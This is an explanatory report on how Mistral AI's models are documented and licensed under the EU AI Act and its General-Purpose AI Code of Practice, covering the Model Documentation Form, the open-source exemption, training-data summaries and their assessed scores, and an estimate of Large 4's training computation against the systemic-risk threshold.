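# Mistral AI and the Transparency Chapter of the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

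## What Mistral signed and what it requires

Mistral AI is a French developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In the summer of 2025 it signed the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). The Code is for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Its Transparency chapter commits each signatory to document the models it covers and to keep the documentation current. Signatories give part of the documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own AI system. They give the rest to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises model providers, only when it asks.

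Mistral has published at least some of this documentation, although the chapter does not require it to publish any. Mistral AI's *Models*, a page in the AI Governance Hub section of the company's website, is an index of its models "and their technical documentation". The evidence is strongest for Mistral Large 3, its December 2025 flagship. In June 2026, the hub's page for that model, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, offered a zip file labelled "Last documentation". It is harder to establish what Mistral has given the AI Office, because the AI Act requires the authorities to keep such information confidential. Mistral has also published summaries of the data it used to train some models, but a different rule requires those, and people often confuse the two rules.

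### The signature

The AI Act, the EU law behind the Code, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the Code gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The final text was published on 10 July 2025. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

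Mistral signed all three chapters. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes 21 companies that signed the whole Code, Mistral among them, and one, xAI, that signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list has no dates, but press reports place Mistral's signature within a three-week period. On 31 July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex counted Mistral among the companies that had already confirmed their commitment (*Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models*, 2025). The first official list came out the next day and included Mistral, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025).

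At the same time, Mistral was urging the Commission to postpone the Act's main obligations by two years. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the request on 3 July 2025 in an open letter with the heads of more than forty other European companies. The letter is known by its slogan, "Stop the Clock".

Signing the Code has modest legal weight. In its invitation to providers, the European Commission (2025) described signing as a signal of intent to adhere to the Code, and said it would focus enforcement for signatories on whether they did so. A provider that does not sign must still meet all its obligations under the Act and prove its compliance by other means. Under the Code's objectives, even a signatory's adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

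### Article 53 and the three measures

Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires a provider to draw up technical documentation of its model, covering the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and to keep it up to date so that the AI Office and national authorities can have it on request. Annex XI lists the minimum content. Point (b) requires documentation that lets downstream providers understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own obligations, and Annex XII lists its minimum content. Point (c) requires a policy for complying with copyright law, and point (d) requires a public summary of the training content.

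The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* covers points (a) and (b) and contains a single commitment with three measures. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, chair and vice-chair of the working group responsible for the chapter, signed its introductory note.

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to document a model by the time it places the model on the EU market. The documentation must cover at least every item in the Model Documentation Form (the Form), a template in the chapter's appendix. A signatory may use its own layout, so the lack of a completed Form on its website does not show whether the documentation exists. The signatory must update the documentation when relevant facts change, including when it releases a new version of the same model, and must keep superseded versions until ten years after the model went on the market. If the measure applies to a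 model that Mistral released in December 2025, the company must keep every version of the model's documentation until December 2035.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider under the Act. Its commitments then cover only the modification, and it does not have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories should give downstream providers their part of the documentation without being asked. Downstream providers can request more if they need it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product or to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request, "save for exceptional circumstances". Trade secrets and intellectual property rights limit what downstream providers can demand.

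The AI Office, by contrast, receives information only on request. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. The AI Office sets the deadline for each request, so the 14-day limit does not apply. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model. An authority examining recruitment software that runs on a Mistral model might need to do this, since the software company would not know how Mistral had trained the model.

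Signatories commit to publishing contact information, on their website if they have one, so that the AI Office and downstream providers know where to send their requests. This is the only information Measure 1.2 requires them to make public. They "are encouraged to consider" whether they can also disclose the documentation itself to the public, in whole or in part, so a company that considered this and decided to publish nothing would still have kept its commitment.

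Measure 1.3, the shortest, requires signatories to check the documentation for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from unintended alteration. It encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but doesn't name any. It also doesn't provide for an outside audit, so in practice a regulator would discover a careless record only by requesting it.

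### The Form and its recipients

The *Model Documentation Form* has eight blocks. Beside each item are tick boxes for the AI Office, the national authorities and downstream providers.

| Block of the Form | What downstream providers receive | What only the authorities can obtain, on request |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's legal name; model name and versions; release dates; any earlier models it derives from | Evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash |
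| Model properties | Architecture; types and maximum sizes of input and output; number of parameters as a range | Design specifications and the reasons for them; number of parameters to two significant figures (AI Office only) |
| Distribution and licences | Channels through which they can obtain the model; type of licence; any extra assets, such as training code | Level of access through each channel on the EU market; a link to the licence itself |
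| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; suitable types of AI system; means of integration; required hardware and software | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Stages and techniques of training; reasons for the key design choices |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Types of data; broad categories of origin; methods of curation | How the provider obtained and selected the data; its quantity and scope; measures against unsuitable sources and bias |
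| Computational resources | Nothing | Training time; amount of computation; method of measurement |
| Energy consumption | Nothing | Energy used in training; benchmarked computation for running the model; methods of measurement |

Downstream providers thus get the information they need to build the model into a product, and only they receive the details on integration, hardware and software. They do not learn from the Form how much computation or energy the training used. Several figures come in two levels of precision. For example, the AI Office can obtain the amount of training computation to two significant figures, while a national authority sees only the order of magnitude.

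In its ordinary publicity, Mistral discloses more on some items than the Form requires. The Form gives downstream providers only a size range, which for Large 3 would be 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), Mistral AI's launch announcement, published the actual figure of 675 billion parameters in total, of which 41 billion are active at a time. It also reported that the model was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but did not give the training time or the total computation. Companies volunteer less about data, computation and energy, so the Form's blocks on those subjects are a better test of openness.

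*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece by the think tank Open Future, reproduces a passage from the Large 3 documentation that gives some idea of how Mistral handled the data block. The section heading, "Information on the data used for training, testing, and validation", is identical to the one in the Form, which suggests but does not prove that Mistral worked from the template. According to the passage, the training data included public material from the internet, non-public datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data that Mistral generated itself, and what users typed into and received from products such as the chatbot Le Chat.

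Those sources closely match the Form's tick boxes for the origin of data, which downstream providers are meant to see. They are also meant to see a description of how the model provider cleaned and processed the data, with a recommended length of 300 words. The passage contains little about this beyond an assurance that Mistral curated the data for broad coverage and quality.

The Form has no field for evaluation results, even though Article 53(1)(a) mentions them. The Act's detailed requirements for documenting evaluations are in Section 2 of Annex XI, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories deal with that section under Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter.

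### The open-source exemption

Mistral may be exempt from these requirements for many of its models. Article 53(2) of the Act exempts models that meet its open-source conditions from the duties in points (a) and (b), and the Transparency chapter likewise exempts them from its three measures. To qualify, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numerical values that training produces), and information on its architecture and use.

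Many open-weight models, meaning those whose trained parameters anyone can download, therefore fail the test because of their licences. The Commission set out the licence conditions in its July 2025 guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose models. A licence disqualifies the model if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, restricts users above a certain size, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A qualifying licence may require credit to the original developer, or require people who pass the model on to use the same or comparable terms. The guidelines also allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

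The provider must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly, for instance by making access conditional on buying a support contract. It can sell optional services as long as the model itself remains free. When Large 3 launched, Mistral charged $0.50 per million input tokens (fragments of text) to use it on Mistral's own platform, but also offered the weights for download under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. Because customers can run the model without paying Mistral, the paid service should not disqualify the company from the exemption.

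The provider of a model with systemic risk must supply the full documentation whatever the model's licence. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Mistral's documentation duties for a model can therefore depend as much on the computation used to train it as on the terms of its release.

The exemption covers only some of Mistral's models. For those, signing the Transparency chapter does not oblige Mistral to do anything, and any documentation it supplies is voluntary. For models with narrower licences, the commitment applies in full, and whether Mistral has kept it depends on those releases. Mistral's own announcements do not make this distinction. It released the whole Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0 and still told customers that they could find technical documentation on the hub, and it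 repeated the sentence when it launched Mistral Small 4 in March 2026. It may want one routine for all its customers, or it may prefer not to depend on an exemption that a finding of systemic risk would remove.

### The public summary

Unlike the Form, the summary of training content required by Article 53(1)(d) must be made public, and providers of open-source models are not exempt from it. Article 53(2) exempts them only from points (a) and (b), so a company that doesn't have to complete the Form could still breach the Act by not publishing a summary.

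The two documents also serve different readers. The Form is for regulators and business customers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. A newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its articles has no right to see the Form, but it can read the summary.

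The provider must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission approved on 24 July 2025. For material it scraped from the web, the provider must list the top 10% of domain names by volume. The Form has no field for this list.

The documents overlap somewhat, which explains why people confuse them. The Form's categories for the origin of data come from the template for the summary, and according to Measure 1.2, some of the same information may have to appear in the summary. Open Future's article shows how easy it is to confuse the two. It compared the passage from the Large 3 documentation with the summary template and found that the passage fell far short. The comparison fairly showed that Mistral had not yet published a meaningful summary in December 2025, four months after the duty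 began to apply to new models. It did not establish whether the technical documentation was adequate, because the template does not govern that document.

The Act requires Mistral, OpenAI and Google to publish the summary, and would do so even if they had not signed the Code. Open Future also argued that the three companies had committed themselves to the summary by signing, but the Transparency chapter's commitment covers only points (a) and (b).

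Mistral has since published summaries for its Ministral 3 models, the small models in the Mistral 3 family. *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave one of these summaries a C for both transparency and usefulness.

### The timetable

The duties in Article 53 took effect on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market from that day. The Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among those powers. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

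Under Measure 1.2, Mistral committed to answer formal requests made under the Act's enforcement provisions, but the AI Office could not make such requests before August 2026. Anything Mistral gave the AI Office before then was voluntary. The measure's commitment to downstream providers applied from August 2025. From that date, a customer building on a new model that the exemption did not cover could expect the model's documentation, and an answer to further questions within 14 days.

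By late October 2026 the hub's index listed 42 model families, 15 of them dated after 2 August 2025. These dates do not always determine which deadline applies. On the hub, Mistral AI's page *Mistral Medium 3.0* lists Medium 3.5, dated 29 April 2026, as a version within a family that began on 7 May 2025. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as the same model. If Medium 3.5 came out of the 2025 run, Mistral could argue that it has until August 2027 to comply. If Mistral pre-trained it in a new run, the duties applied on the day of release, regardless of the family name.

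The AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and lawmakers took up in 2026, was meant mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal left unchanged the documentation duties in Article 53, the open-source exemption and the dates for general-purpose models. It also sought to give the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which for Mistral would include products such as Le Chat.

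## Mistral 3 and Small 4: the open-source releases and their training-data summaries

On 2 December 2025, four months after the duties in Article 53 took effect, Mistral AI released the Mistral 3 family, made up of Large 3 and three small models called Ministral 3, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each small model came in a base version, an instruction-following version, and a version that reasons at length before it answers. Large 3 came in base and instruction-following versions. All the models can interpret images as well as text and are under the Apache 2.0 licence.

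Mistral Small 4 followed on 16 March 2026, also under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral stated the licence that day in a post from its account for developers, which is reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Mistral releases Mistral Small 4 model under Apache 2.0 licence* (2026). The model has 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active at a time, according to Mistral AI's documentation.

Apache 2.0 meets the licence requirement for the open-source exemption, and anyone can download the weights. The exemption also requires public information on a model's architecture and use, where the case for Large 3 is slightly weaker than for the small models. Mistral released a research paper on the architecture of Ministral 3, but the European Open Source AI Index, which rates AI models for openness, found no paper for Large 3. Mistral did publish Large 3's basic design and size, which is probably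 enough. If the exemption holds, Mistral does not have to provide a Model Documentation Form for these five models, but it must still publish a summary of their training content.

A finding of systemic risk would end Large 3's exemption, and Mistral would then have to document the model in full. This question is much less likely to arise for the smaller models. On its hub, Mistral classifies both versions of Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. *Leanstral*, the hub's page for a specialised model built on Small 4, gives Small 4 the same label. These labels are weak evidence, because it is unclear whether Mistral would use them to flag systemic risk at all. Neither Mistral nor the AI Office is known to have said publicly whether Large 3 is a systemic-risk model, and Mistral has not published how much computation it used to train the model, which would show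 whether the Act's presumption of systemic risk applies.

### Eight months without a summary

Mistral launched the Mistral 3 family without a public summary. It described the training data only in a short passage of the Large 3 technical documentation, and Open Future criticised that passage a week later. Even that information is missing from *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the model card by NVIDIA, which helped Mistral optimise the model. Every field on training data in the card is marked "Undisclosed".

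Open Future suspected that Mistral, OpenAI and Google were stalling. Until enforcement began, each company could wait for a rival to publish the first full summary.

On the day of the launch, another critic had accused Mistral of "open-washing", or passing off a model with open weights as open source (Liesenfeld, 2025). Writing for the European Open Source AI Index, Liesenfeld argued that nobody can properly evaluate a model or test its compliance without documented data, and that releases like Mistral's draw attention away from smaller projects that do provide it, such as the Swiss Apertus models. Mistral had recently signed a letter from the Open Source Initiative in favour of open data.

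Liesenfeld's standard is stricter than the Act's, under which a company can keep its training data secret and still qualify for the exemption. For an exempt model, the public summary is the only account of the training data that the Act guarantees to anyone.

Developers across the industry were slow to publish training-data summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that the leading developers still had not published any. On 4 August, two days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab evaluated a summary for Ministral 3 3B it had found on Mistral's governance hub.

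It is not certain when Mistral AI wrote its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The lab's archived copy gives 31 July 2025 as the date of the last update, but the lab's own record gives 31 July 2026.

The later year is much more likely. Mistral gave 2 December 2025 as the date the model reached the EU market, four months after 31 July 2025. The Commission had published the template only a week before that July date. In June 2026, the hub's page for Large 3 offered a zip file of documentation but no separate summary, although the zip file could have contained one.

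If Mistral mistyped the year, it finished the summary about eight months late, two days before enforcement began. If the printed date is right, Mistral already had a summary when Open Future complained that there was none.

### What Mistral disclosed about Ministral 3 3B

The summary is five pages long and covers all three variants of the model. Mistral ticked the highest of three boxes for the amount of text, "More than 10 trillions tokens", and the middle one for images, between 1 million and 1 billion. The template asks only for these broad ranges, so Mistral gave the detail required. It gave July 2025 as the date of its latest data collection.

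Mistral also listed an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1, as a dependency. That model came out in March 2025, before the duties applied, so its summary is not due until August 2027. Until then, people can trace only part of what went into the 3B model.

Mistral named only one dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and did not specify which edition it used. As the AI Accountability Lab explained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), Common Crawl issues dated editions. Without the date, nobody can check whether a particular page was included. Mistral described its other public datasets only by type: general reference works, academic and technical material, and government or legal documents.

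One question in the template is whether the company has commercial licences from rights holders. Mistral ticked "Other" rather than yes or no and wrote that it concludes "data access agreements" with rights holders or their representatives. It did not name any of them, or any of the outside companies that supplied it with synthetic and human-curated data.

The most serious gaps concern the web pages that Mistral collected itself. Mistral confirmed that it used crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, but wrote "NA" in the field for their names. A website can tell a particular crawler not to copy its pages by naming it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Mistral stated that its crawlers are designed to respect robots.txt, but a publisher who doesn't know the crawlers' names would have to exclude every unfamiliar crawler to be sure of excluding Mistral's.

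The summary does not list crawled domains either. Mistral instead described kinds of website: general-knowledge sites, academic and technical repositories, and official or legal sites such as patent portals. News sites are not among its examples, and a newspaper could not tell from the summary whether Mistral had copied its articles.

Mistral disclosed that it trained the model on what people typed into its other products, unless they had opted out, but it did not name those products in this legally required document. In the technical documentation for Large 3, which it published voluntarily, it had named two, Le Chat and AI Studio.

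Mistral also trained the model on synthetic data. It generated some of this data with Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3 and internal models it did not name, and obtained the rest from other companies.

Mistral described its filtering in general terms. It said it chose public datasets whose makers already screen out illegal material, then removed more with its own filters and safety classifiers.

All this is hard to reconcile with a page in Mistral AI's help centre, *Does Mistral disclose its training datasets?*, which was still online after the summaries appeared. There the company states, "We do not disclose the datasets used to train our models." Mistral has long held this position. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of its index of AI companies' openness, quoted an older version of the statement in December 2025.

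Apart from naming Common Crawl, the summary is consistent with that policy, since Mistral disclosed kinds of data and almost no datasets. But the template requires companies to name their large public datasets and most-crawled domains, so a company that refuses on principle to do so cannot complete it properly.

### How the summaries scored

The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries with a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed from earlier research on the quality of technical documentation. The method has 242 checks, divided among seven parts of the template and the document as a whole. It produces a transparency score, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, based on whether its intended readers can find, understand and act on it. The grades are the judgement of independent researchers and have no legal force.

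The AI Accountability Lab gave the training-data summary for Ministral 3 3B 57.93% for transparency and 58.93% for usefulness, a C on both. The summary did best on data processing, with full marks for transparency. It did badly on crawled data, with about 40% on both measures and only 25% for completeness. The section on user data got zero for clarity, and the one on synthetic data got zero for usefulness. The assessors found that Mistral mostly followed the template's structure but gave less detail than required.

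Mistral's other four summaries also have a C on both measures, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, the main page of the AI Accountability Lab's project. The figures below come from the lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, which gives whole percentages and shows both Ministral scores as 58.

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency on crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|
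| Pleias 1.0 (Pleias) | 94 | 97 | 88 |
| Apertus v1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | 86 | 96 | 80 |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | 75 | 73 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60 | 53 | 61 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 58 | 49 | 69 |
| Ministral 3, all three sizes (Mistral) | 58 | 58 | 40 |
| Large 3 and Small 4 (Mistral) | 54 | 58 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | 43 | 41 | 0 |

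For these models, Mistral scored higher than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for usefulness, but well below all three for transparency on crawled data. Large 3 and Small 4 scored lower than the Ministral models mainly because of the section on synthetic data, where they got 26% for transparency and the Ministral models got 57%.

In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. It also said that some companies had not named their crawlers, and gave Mistral as its example. It called this "a clear actionable omission" because without the names, rights holders cannot tell when someone is scraping their content or block the scraping.

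The lab also complained that the summaries were hard to find. It came across Mistral's almost by accident, on a dedicated page, although under the Act's guidance a summary should appear alongside the model.

The lab did praise Mistral for publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, as Anthropic also had. These summaries often differed in important details, such as the date each model reached the market. Google had published a single document for a broad family of models, even where the models and their training differed significantly. Rights holders need separate summaries to find out which model used their work.

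For the Ministral models, though, the practical gain is small, because the 8B model's summary, also titled *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), matches the 3B model's almost word for word, including the date of 31 July 2025.

### The case for secrecy

It is unclear whether Mistral has answered these criticisms. The AI Accountability Lab mentions a Euractiv article of 7 August 2026 that quoted model providers about the findings, but the Lab does not name the providers. Later that month, Euractiv asked Mistral and four other developers whether the Commission had contacted them about their compliance with the Act. None replied immediately, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

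Mistral AI comes closest to a defence on its help page, where it says that keeping its datasets private protects its intellectual property and helps it maintain the quality of its models. This argument has some force, because developers compete partly on how well they choose their data, and a ranked list of domains would show rivals which sources Mistral had found worth collecting.

Recital 107 of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces in its notice on the template, calls for "due account" of the need to protect trade secrets and for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed.

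The European Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it wrote the template for training-data summaries. According to its *General FAQ*, it chose the details to disclose through "a careful balancing exercise". The template accepts ranges instead of exact sizes, which would reveal more, and has no field for the proportions in which a company mixes its sources. A company that withholds the remaining items is in effect asking for more protection than the Commission already built in.

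Open Future doubts that the developers' lists of domains would reveal anything worth protecting because, in its view, all the major developers train on more or less the same public web and their lists would be nearly identical. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until the companies publish their lists.

The argument is weakest for the crawler's name. Crawlers normally send their names to every site they visit, so the name is hardly a secret. Disclosing the name would also reveal nothing about how Mistral selects its data.

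### Models with no summary

The AI Accountability Lab has now found 80 summaries across all providers. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none. Two of the 46 are Mistral's coding models Devstral 2 and Devstral Small. Google has 14 models on the list, Anthropic has six and OpenAI has four.

The lab describes this list as preliminary, and a missing entry does not prove a breach. A model built on another may not need its own summary unless it differs significantly from the original. The lab could also have overlooked a document, since it found the others hard to locate.

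Mistral does not list Medium 3.5 or Large 4, two of its most important releases of 2026, among the models with a training-data summary or among those without one.

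## Large 4, Medium 3.5 and Devstral 2: releases under restricted licences

Anyone can download the weights of Large 4, Medium 3.5 and the coding model Devstral 2 and run the models on their own machines. Mistral calls Large 4 "fully open-weight". But the open-source exemption also depends on the licence, and Mistral released these three models under more restrictive terms than Large 3 or Small 4. If a model's terms don't meet the Commission's test, Mistral must draw up the documentation set out in the Form.

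### What the licences restrict

Mistral released Devstral 2, which has 123 billion parameters, on 9 December 2025 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. A company whose "global consolidated monthly revenue" exceeds $20 million has no rights under this licence and must ask Mistral for a commercial one. The Commission's guidelines deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences restrict users above a certain size, so Devstral 2 is not exempt.

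On the same day, Mistral released a smaller version, Devstral Small 2, under Apache 2.0. The smaller model qualifies for the open-source exemption, so Mistral has to complete the Form only for Devstral 2. The AI Accountability Lab found no public summary for either model.

Medium 3.5 is harder to judge. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, calls the model's licence a "Modified MIT license" but does not explain the modification. If Mistral reused the revenue limit from Devstral 2, Medium 3.5 does not qualify for the exemption either. A milder change, such as a requirement to credit Mistral, would not affect the exemption. Either way, if Medium 3.5 counts as part of the 2025 model, its documentation is not due until August 2027.

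For Large 4, Mistral wrote a new licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as an adapted MIT licence that lets people use, modify, retrain and redistribute the model, commercially or otherwise. But any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

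Under the licence, a company provides a model as a service when outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have "meaningful control over the inputs", the settings or the training data. A software firm can build Large 4 into a fixed feature of its product without asking Mistral, but a cloud company that wants to rent out access to the model has to negotiate. Cornelißen points out that the licence does not settle the cases in between, such as a product whose customers can type almost any prompt.

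Large 4's licence is more generous to most big companies than Devstral 2's. A carmaker with billions in revenue can run Large 4 internally for free, but would have to pay for Devstral 2. Large 4 still fails the Commission's test, because the guidelines disqualify a licence that requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, similarly calls the model "open weights" and not open source in the strict sense.

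Mistral has a weak case for the exemption, because the restriction protects its income from hosting and the Act reserves the exemption for models that a provider does not monetise. Mistral could argue that the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, which the EU's Court of Justice could overrule, and that nearly every user gets the freedoms the Act lists.

Models that Mistral offers only through its own service cannot be exempt, because the Act exempts only models whose weights the provider has published. Large 4 was available only through Mistral's service for its first 23 days, from the start of a paid public preview on 6 October 2026 until Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 29 October. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), written during the preview, reports that Mistral's documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming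 soon".

The Act treats access through an API as one way of placing a model on the market, so the documentation was very probably due on 6 October. By then the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for two months. Mistral would also have had to update the documentation before the end of the month, because it kept training the model during the preview. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%.

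### Large 4 and the Form

The table below shows how much of the Form an outsider could complete for Large 4. It draws on Mistral's two launch posts, its developer documentation, press coverage of the launch, and Cornelißen and Maier's account of the model card and licence. "None known" means that none of these sources is known to contain the information, though Mistral may have supplied it privately.

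| Item in the Form | Public? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name and version | Yes | Mistral AI; Mistral Large 4, version 26.10 |
| Evidence of authenticity | Yes | Mistral's own Hugging Face page and API |
| Release dates | Yes | 6 October 2026 (preview); 29 October 2026 (weights) |
| Earlier models it derives from | Yes | None; Mistral trained it from scratch |
| Architecture | Yes | Mixture of experts, with a separate component for images |
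| Design specifications and reasons | Partly | 4 of 128 experts, plus a shared one, handle each token; reasons not known |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | Text and images in, text out; up to 1 million tokens of context |
| Number of parameters | Yes | 1.05 trillion, of which 49 billion are active |
| Distribution channels | Yes | Mistral's API, Hugging Face, Microsoft Foundry and others |
| Licence | Yes | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |
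| Extra assets | Partly | A compressed version and sample code for running the model; no training code known |
| Acceptable use policy | Partly | Mistral's general policy; unclear how far it binds people who download the weights |
| Intended uses and suitable systems | Partly | Coding, cybersecurity, finance, law and software agents; no full list known |
| Integration, hardware and software | Yes | API features; eight Nvidia B300 chips for the standard version |
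| Training stages and techniques | Partly | Reinforcement learning after the initial training; few details |
| Reasons for training choices | No | None known |
| Types of training data | Partly | Text in more than 160 languages; no full breakdown known |
| Origin of the data | No | None known |
| How Mistral obtained and selected it | No | None known |
| Quantity and scope of the data | Partly | Languages only; no token count known |
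| Methods of curation | No | None known |
| Measures against unsuitable sources and bias | No | None known |
| Training time | Partly | About two months |
| Amount of computation and method of measurement | No | Only the number and type of chips |
| Energy used in training and method of measurement | No | None known |
| Computation for running the model and method of measurement | No | None known |

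Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process any one token. It has more than a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Some accounts give 52 billion, which Cornelißen explains as the same count with the input and output layers included.

A downstream provider could fill in most of its share of the Form from public sources. The origin of the data and the methods of curation are missing, but the provider can ask Mistral for both. Mistral said in its launch post that it had worked with companies in finance, shipping, pharmaceuticals and other industries "to train ML4", its abbreviation for the model. It did not explain whether those companies supplied data, which a bank deciding whether to build on Large 4 might well want to know.

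The other large gaps are in items that only the authorities can obtain, so they do not show a breach.

In its preview post, Mistral promised to share more details of the architecture and of its post-training methods, meaning the training that follows the initial run on raw data. The day after the weights came out, Cornelißen wrote that a detailed technical report was still to follow. Neither that report nor a public summary of Large 4's training content is known to have appeared by early December 2026. Of the two, the Act requires only the summary, which was due when the model reached the market.

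### An estimate of the training computation

Mistral has not published the amount of training computation, which is the most legally important of the missing figures. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which removes the exemption under any licence. The estimate below is based on public facts and a few assumptions, and uses two methods that the Commission's guidelines accept.

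One method starts from the data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training process works out how to correct it. The total is therefore

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes about 2.9 × 10^11 operations per token, so the total reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens. That is a large amount of text but not an implausible one, since Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

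Another way to estimate training compute is to start from the hardware. Mistral reports using 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each performed 10^15 useful operations per second, about 40% of the rated maximum at the 16-bit precision common in training, together they would perform 3.8 × 10^18 per second and reach 10^25 operations in about 30 days.

Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training used 4,000 chips and lasted "roughly two months". Sixty days at the assumed rate comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

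That result may be too high, since it would imply about 67 trillion tokens, nearly double the Qwen3 figure, if Mistral had spent all the computation on ordinary training. Large clusters lose time to faults, and mixture-of-experts models often use their chips less efficiently than simpler models. Reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also tends to run at a lower rate. Still, the total would stay under 10^25 only if the chips averaged about half the assumed rate or less.

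The two months also exclude the three weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights. If that work had used every chip at the assumed rate, it would have added as much as 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Large 4 probably exceeded the threshold, though a published token count could show that it did not.

Mistral already has to complete the Form for Large 4, because the model's licence disqualifies it from the exemption. Crossing the threshold would not change that, but Mistral would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks, document its evaluations under Section 2 of Annex XI, and apply the Code's Safety and Security chapter. By the same formula, Large 3 would cross the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens and lose the exemption it still has.

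A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue to the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk. Such risk stems from high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, and Large 4 is well behind those models overall. Cornelißen reports that it scored 26 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

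Mistral's own publicity would make the case harder to argue. Mistral advertised Large 4 as one of the world's top five models on the same company's index of cybersecurity skills, and gave state authorities and vetted partners a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" for testing. According to Cornelißen, Mistral has acknowledged since the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems. It plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months, but people who run their own copy will get the changes only if they install a new version.

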